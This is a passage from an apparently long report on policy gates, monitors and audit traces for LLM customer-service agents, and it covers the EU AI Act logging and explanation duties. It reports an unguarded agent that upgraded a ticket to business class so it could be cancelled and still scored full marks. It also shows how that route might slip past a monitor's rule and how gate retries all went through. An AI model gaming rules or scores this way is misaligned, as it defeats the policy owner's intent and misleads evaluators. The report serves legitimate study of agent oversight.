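The retail gain could be due to chance, but the telecom gain is far too large for that. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecom requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. Many of the steps also happen on the customer's phone. If the agent doesn't ask the customer to restart the phone, a gate can't catch the omission because there is no call to inspect.

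The gain depends on having both the graph and the guide, a separate model that tracks progress. Giving the agent the graph without the guide didn't help it complete more of the tasks that require a change. On 40 telecom tasks, the guide scored 35.0% with the ordinary policy text and 67.5% with the graph.

PolicyGuide offers no guarantee, because a language model judges whether each step is complete. Its code blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message but then lets the agent retry. When Kang and colleagues forced such retries in a stress test, every retry went through. In the telecom tests, 142 of 160 runs reached the right outcome, but only 90 of those followed the required order. The guide costs $0.34 to $0.56 per task and makes conversations take more than five times as long to run.

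### Repairs that follow the rules but miss the request

A proved repair can still be useless if the condition describing the user's intent is wrong or missing. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. An agent proposes to spend 70 more, and the program reduces this to 40. That is reasonable for a donation but useless for a train ticket that costs 70. The program can prove that 40 is within the budget, but someone has to specify whether a smaller amount is acceptable.

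Its most common repairs raise the same problem. A customer who wanted a refund on a gift card may not want it on a credit card they no longer use. Paying for a flight change by card satisfies the rule against certificates, but it charges real money to someone who expected to use a voucher. In one telecom case, an agent requested payment for a bill that wasn't overdue, and the program switched the request to the customer's overdue bill. The task probably required this switch, since the same agent made it after receiving feedback in another task with the same bills and succeeded. But the switch would have been wrong if the customer had asked to pay the other bill early.

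When a repair would change money, dates or destinations, the agent does better to ask the customer than to make a replacement call. For example, it could say that the airline doesn't accept the certificate for this change and ask whether to charge the card. Some repairs, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, don't require asking the customer.

An agent that searches for permitted steps can also defeat the policy's purpose. In one unguarded airline run reported by He and colleagues, a customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the run received full marks on the benchmark.

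Soteria's monitor would have stopped the first attempt to cancel because the agent hadn't checked whether any flights had already been flown. But Soteria's published cancellation rule requires only that a lookup has shown a business-class cabin. An agent that did that check and looked up the upgraded reservation again could apparently cancel it without breaking a rule. To prevent this, the airline would have to write a rule based on the cabin at the time of booking.

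## Execution traces as explanations and audit records

When an agent upgrades a ticket to business class and then cancels it, the airline's database shows an ordinary cancelled business-class booking. An auditor who looks only at that record has no reason to object to the refund. An execution trace also shows the upgrade shortly before the cancellation, so the auditor can tell that the agent itself made the ticket eligible for cancellation.

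Customers usually need less detail. A customer denied a refund mainly wants to know which facts counted against them and which part of the policy applies.

### A trace of the refused cancellation

The customer in the running example has an uninsured economy ticket booked 13 days ago and claims to have booked it this morning. Suppose the customer also writes "I have the flu" and answers "yes" when the agent asks whether to cancel. A complete trace could contain these entries:

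| Entry | Recorded value | Source | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and rules | Policy version 12, rule base version 12.3 | Company archive | Compare with the archived files |
| Proposed call | Cancel reservation r | Language model | Read the stored output |
| Time of decision | 4 June, 15:10 | Server clock | Compare with other server logs |
| Flown | False | Flight records | Recompute |
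| Within24h | False (booked 22 May, 9:40) | Reservation record | Recompute |
| AirlineCancelled | False | Flight status | Recompute |
| Business | False | Reservation record | Recompute |
| Insured | False | Reservation record | Recompute |
| CoveredReason | True | **Model's judgement** of "I have the flu" | Read the message again |
| Confirmation | True | **Model's judgement** of "yes" | Read the conversation again |
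| Rule applied | MayCancel, with the policy's text on the four grounds | Rule base | Compare the rule with the text |
| Verdict | Refuse, because none of the four grounds holds | Gate | Recompute |
| Action | No cancellation; the agent explains the refusal | Tool log and conversation | Check the database and read the reply |

"Recompute" means the auditor runs the same program on the stored database snapshot and compares the result with the trace. The auditor can't recompute the two judgements, because a model made them by interpreting the customer's words. For those, the auditor can only read the messages and decide whether the interpretation was reasonable.

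Each fact in the trace also needs the time the software read it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example from an Arizona health program that limits how many detailed drug tests it pays for. A patient with no positive result for over 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days. The patient takes one on March 23, and on March 26 a screening test detects opioids. This resets the limit to one detailed test every seven days, so the program won't pay for another on March 26. Billing software that read the patient's status before the screening result would approve the claim. The mistake is easy to miss if the trace contains only the old status, but the time of reading reveals it.

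*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between judgement and calculation into a language for planning an agent's work. Each numbered step in a NormCode plan either calls a model or moves data with ordinary code, and it can use only the inputs the plan passes to it. After a run, the software can list the steps that called a model, and an auditor can look up exactly what each one received.

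Guan and colleagues demonstrated NormCode on two tasks. A plan with about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without a mistake, and one with about 50 steps ran NormCode's own compiler. The addition result provides little evidence about models, because the plan generated Python code to do the arithmetic. Neither task tested whether an auditor could find an error.

### Finding the facts that decided the case

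A trace can contain many facts that made no difference. A solver can help to separate them from the ones that did. As in the first section, it proves the refusal by showing that MayCancel contradicts the rule and the facts. Software can then remove the formulas one at a time and leave out any that the contradiction doesn't need. The result is a **minimal conflicting set**:

{the rule, MayCancel, ¬Within24h, ¬AirlineCancelled, ¬Business, ¬Insured}

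If the software removes any one of these, the rest can all be true together. CoveredReason isn't in the set, so an auditor checking this refusal doesn't need to decide whether flu counts as a covered reason. If the customer had insurance, the verdict would depend on that judgement, and the auditor should check it first.

A refusal can have more than one minimal set. If the customer had already flown the first leg, the rule, MayCancel, and Flown would also contradict each other. A customer who received only the first explanation might conclude that insurance would have helped, although the agent can't cancel a partly flown trip for anyone. The log in Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, has a similar limitation because the program stops at the first rule that fails and records only that one. Someone who fixes that problem may then run into a second.

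The auditor can also change one fact and run the rules again. Setting Business to true turns this refusal into an approval, but setting Flown to true does not. The airline could use these results to tell the customer what would have made the ticket eligible. When a fact is missing, the solver's counterexample provides similar information, but the trace should mark it as hypothetical.

The NOMOS compiler keeps a link from each rule to its source clause. A reader can then compare the two, but the link can also make a wrong decision look justified. When the gate wrongly refuses a basic economy cabin upgrade, for example, the trace would show correct facts and quote the policy accurately but omit the clause that allows the upgrade. A more useful trace would list every clause that concerns the same tool, including those the applied rule didn't use.

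### Running the decision again

To replay a decision, an auditor needs everything that could have affected it. Guntupalli (2026), in *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines*, defines the execution state as

S = (D, R, θ, σ)

where D is the input document, R the ordered list of rules, θ the settings and σ the version of the program.

For the airline, D would have to include the database snapshot and the time of the decision. If an auditor reviewed the case a week later and used the date of the audit, a cancellation that the gate correctly allowed 23 hours after booking would look improper.

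Guntupalli tested a rule engine that searches contracts for risky clauses, such as unlimited liability. The engine gave the same result for each of 15 documents in all 20 runs. A language model working alone produced an average of 18.3 different outputs per document in 20 runs, though some may have differed only in wording because its answers were free text. In a smaller test, the model was still inconsistent when required to use a fixed format, but that test used a setting that deliberately adds randomness.

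A successful replay shows that the engine's decision followed from its rules, but not that the decision was correct, because the engine makes the same mistakes each time it runs. On 85 artificial contracts with known answers, it raised 14 false alarms and missed five clauses. In two employment contracts, it missed the clause about lawyers' fees because its rules didn't cover the wording.

Replaying the model's part is harder. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) explains that a model can give different outputs for the same input, even with settings meant to prevent this. Small numerical differences and the way a server groups requests can both change the result. A replay should therefore use the model's stored output instead of calling the model again.

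Mandl and colleagues argue that most of this variation is harmless if a fixed check decides what becomes official. They let π(y) stand for the properties of a result y that later steps use, and treat two results as equivalent when those properties match:

y ≡ y′ ↔ π(y) = π(y′)

For a gate, π(y) could be the tool's name and arguments. Two model outputs that explain a cancellation differently but propose the same call would then be equivalent. The company sets the conditions for acceptance before the run, and a result that fails them never enters the official record.

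They recommend storing the starting state, the path the run took, the result of the check and the accepted state. Their paper proposes a design, illustrated with software development, but does not measure how well such records work. It cites an experiment by Dhage on repeated agent runs in regulated tasks. In that experiment, checking the format of the final output, forcing the choice of tool and limiting the agent to fixed states had mixed effects on consistency. Most configurations gave the same result every time only after the system also validated the agent's plan before any tool call.

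### Protecting the log

Sterling proves two properties of Agentic Redux, in which several agents propose changes and one central program accepts or rejects them. In the simplest example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either proposal fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it by $5,000. The central program tracks all the spending, so it accepts whichever proposal comes first and rejects the other.

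The first theorem guarantees that if the starting state obeys the declared rules, every later state does too. This holds because only the central program can change the state, and it does so only after working out the state that the change would produce and checking that it passes every rule.

Under the second theorem, each decision adds exactly one entry to the log, no other step adds any, and no step alters an existing entry. An approval entry contains the action and the time, and a refusal entry also contains the failed rule and a message. In an extended version, a human supervisor can approve a change that breaks the rules, and the log then records the result of each rule check.

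Sterling provides working code for healthcare billing and for disclosing security flaws, but reports no error rates. The theorems don't cover rules that misstate the real policy, outside information that the surrounding software records wrongly, or the confidentiality of the log, which matters because a trace detailed enough for replay contains a lot of personal data.

They also describe what the program does, so they don't rule out an employee who opens the stored file and edits it. A **hash chain** makes such edits detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. Each fingerprint in the chain depends on the new entry eᵢ and the previous fingerprint:

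hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes "Insured: false" to "Insured: true" in entry 500, the stored fingerprint no longer matches. Recalculating it breaks the link to entry 501, so every later fingerprint would have to be recalculated too. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. Even then, the chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event.

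*PolicyLLM* describes a system with such a log. It turns a policy into decision graphs, validates them with the Z3 solver and applies them to a model's outputs. The hash chain protects the record of its decisions, whether or not they are correct. On a compliance benchmark, the system had the highest policy recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods. By the usual definitions, it missed 28% of what it should have found, and 23% of what it reported was wrong. On a separate test, it made no ungrounded claims (a score of 0), while other methods scored 0.20 to 0.55.

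### Why a model's written reasoning is a weaker record

A model's paragraph explaining a refusal is much easier to read than a table of predicates, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The scope laundering that Wang and colleagues found in 2026 is one example. Also, in Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT tests from the same year, revising the reasoning to pass a logical check hardly changed how often the answer was right.

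Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, want audits to use steps that the computation itself produces. Some explanation methods instead approximate a decision after a system has made it, and the approximation may not match the real computation. A gate's trace meets this standard for the gate's own decision. The auditor can change a recorded fact, rerun the rules and see whether the verdict depended on it. If the auditor deletes a sentence from a model's written reasoning and asks the model again, the answer may stay the same.

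The trace doesn't show why the model proposed a cancellation when the record showed a booking 13 days old. The model may have relied on the customer's claim or failed to compare the dates. The stored inputs can only rule out some explanations. For example, if the model never received the booking date, it can't have used it.

The trace also doesn't record why someone interpreted the policy's "if" as "exactly when". That requires a separate record of how the company wrote the rules, including the versions it rejected and who approved the final one. The NOMOS compiler's report of repaired and rejected rules provides part of this. An approval identifies who accepted an interpretation, but it isn't evidence that the interpretation is right.

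A gate's log doesn't record wrong advice given without a tool call, so auditors also need to read a sample of conversations.

### Turning a trace into plain language

Most customers can't use a minimal conflicting set in its raw form. For a small rule base, an engineer can write one fixed English sentence for each condition, such as "You booked more than 24 hours ago." Software then combines the sentences for the conditions that decided the case, so no language model writes the explanation and none can add a false reason.

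Explaining proofs with fixed sentences becomes impractical when the proofs take many forms. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small model to explain the results of formal checks on financial procedures. A second model reconstructs the formal result from the English explanation alone, and a program compares the reconstruction with the original. If the explanation mentions a step that never happened, that step should appear in the reconstruction and cause a mismatch.

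On 420 test cases, the system scored 90.0% for including only facts from the original, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 combinations of large language models. The comparison used for scoring also helps choose among several candidate explanations, which partly explains the high score. The best single setting reached 61.7%.

An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete. "We refused because you have no insurance" is true of the airline customer, but it omits the other three grounds. Rodriguez and colleagues measure omissions separately, because a good explanation of a long proof doesn't need to list every step. But when an airline refuses a refund, omitting a ground could stop the customer from noticing an error in the airline's records.

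### Whether reviewers find more errors

The studies of these systems measure wrong decisions, refusals and consistency, but not whether having the rules or the trace helps reviewers find more errors or only makes them trust the system more. Guan and colleagues plan to test NormCode with lawyers, clinicians and analysts, and Vatsa and colleagues didn't measure how well human reviewers perform in their Cedar pipeline.

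The closest available evidence is mixed. The error in Australia's Robodebt formula was simple enough for an outsider to spot. A trace would also have made the error easier to find in an individual case, because the entry for fortnightly income would have listed its source as a yearly tax record divided by 26.

In the bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues, most of the computer scientists would have published their programs, but few of the programs were correct. They had written the code themselves, which may have made them more confident than an independent reviewer would be. But independence doesn't guarantee success either, since NOMOS's hand-written reference rules contain the same mistake about cabin upgrades as the compiled ones.

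Traces probably help reviewers catch wrong facts more than wrong rules. A reviewer can compare "Insured: false" with the customer's insurance certificate, but has to know the rest of the policy to recognise a mistaken rule. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same decisions, some of them wrong, and show the traces to only one group. They should count the wrong decisions each group accepts as well as those it catches, and report errors in facts and rules separately.

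### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. An airline's cancellation agent is probably not high-risk, but a system that decides who is eligible for public benefits probably is.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release, and to monitor its operation (Mishcon, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). The Act doesn't list the exact data to store (*Record keeping*, a technical guide to the Act), so a company has to decide whether to keep database snapshots or each predicate's value.

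The logging duty doesn't apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally subject to these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefits agency with an older system may have until then.

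Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation when a high-risk system from Annex III contributes to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, describes this as a right to a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

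This right applies from 2 August 2026, according to the guide, and the amendment doesn't change Article 86. But the amendment delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The right depends on those rules, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

Guan and colleagues write that NormCode's audit trail satisfies requirements like those in the Act, but a log alone can't settle that. The traces described here would supply part of what the two articles require:

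| Requirement | What a trace supplies | What it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | Proposed calls, checks and results | Wrong advice given without a tool call |
| Help identify risks | Refusals, errors and missing facts | Harm from a mistaken rule that runs normally |
| Help identify substantial modifications | Versions of the rules, program and model | A decision on whether a change is substantial |
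| Support monitoring | Refusal rates and changes over time | Violations that no rule covers |
| Explain the main elements of a decision | The deciding facts and their policy clauses | Wording that the affected person can understand |
| Explain the system's role | Which entries came from a model, a rule or a person | How much an official relied on the result when making the final decision |

The last gap matters when the software only recommends an outcome. Suppose a rule engine recommends refusing an application for benefits and a caseworker approves the refusal ten seconds later. The trace can show both events and the time between them. To explain the system's role properly, the agency also needs to know whether the caseworker read the file, which it can learn only by asking caseworkers to record their own reasons.
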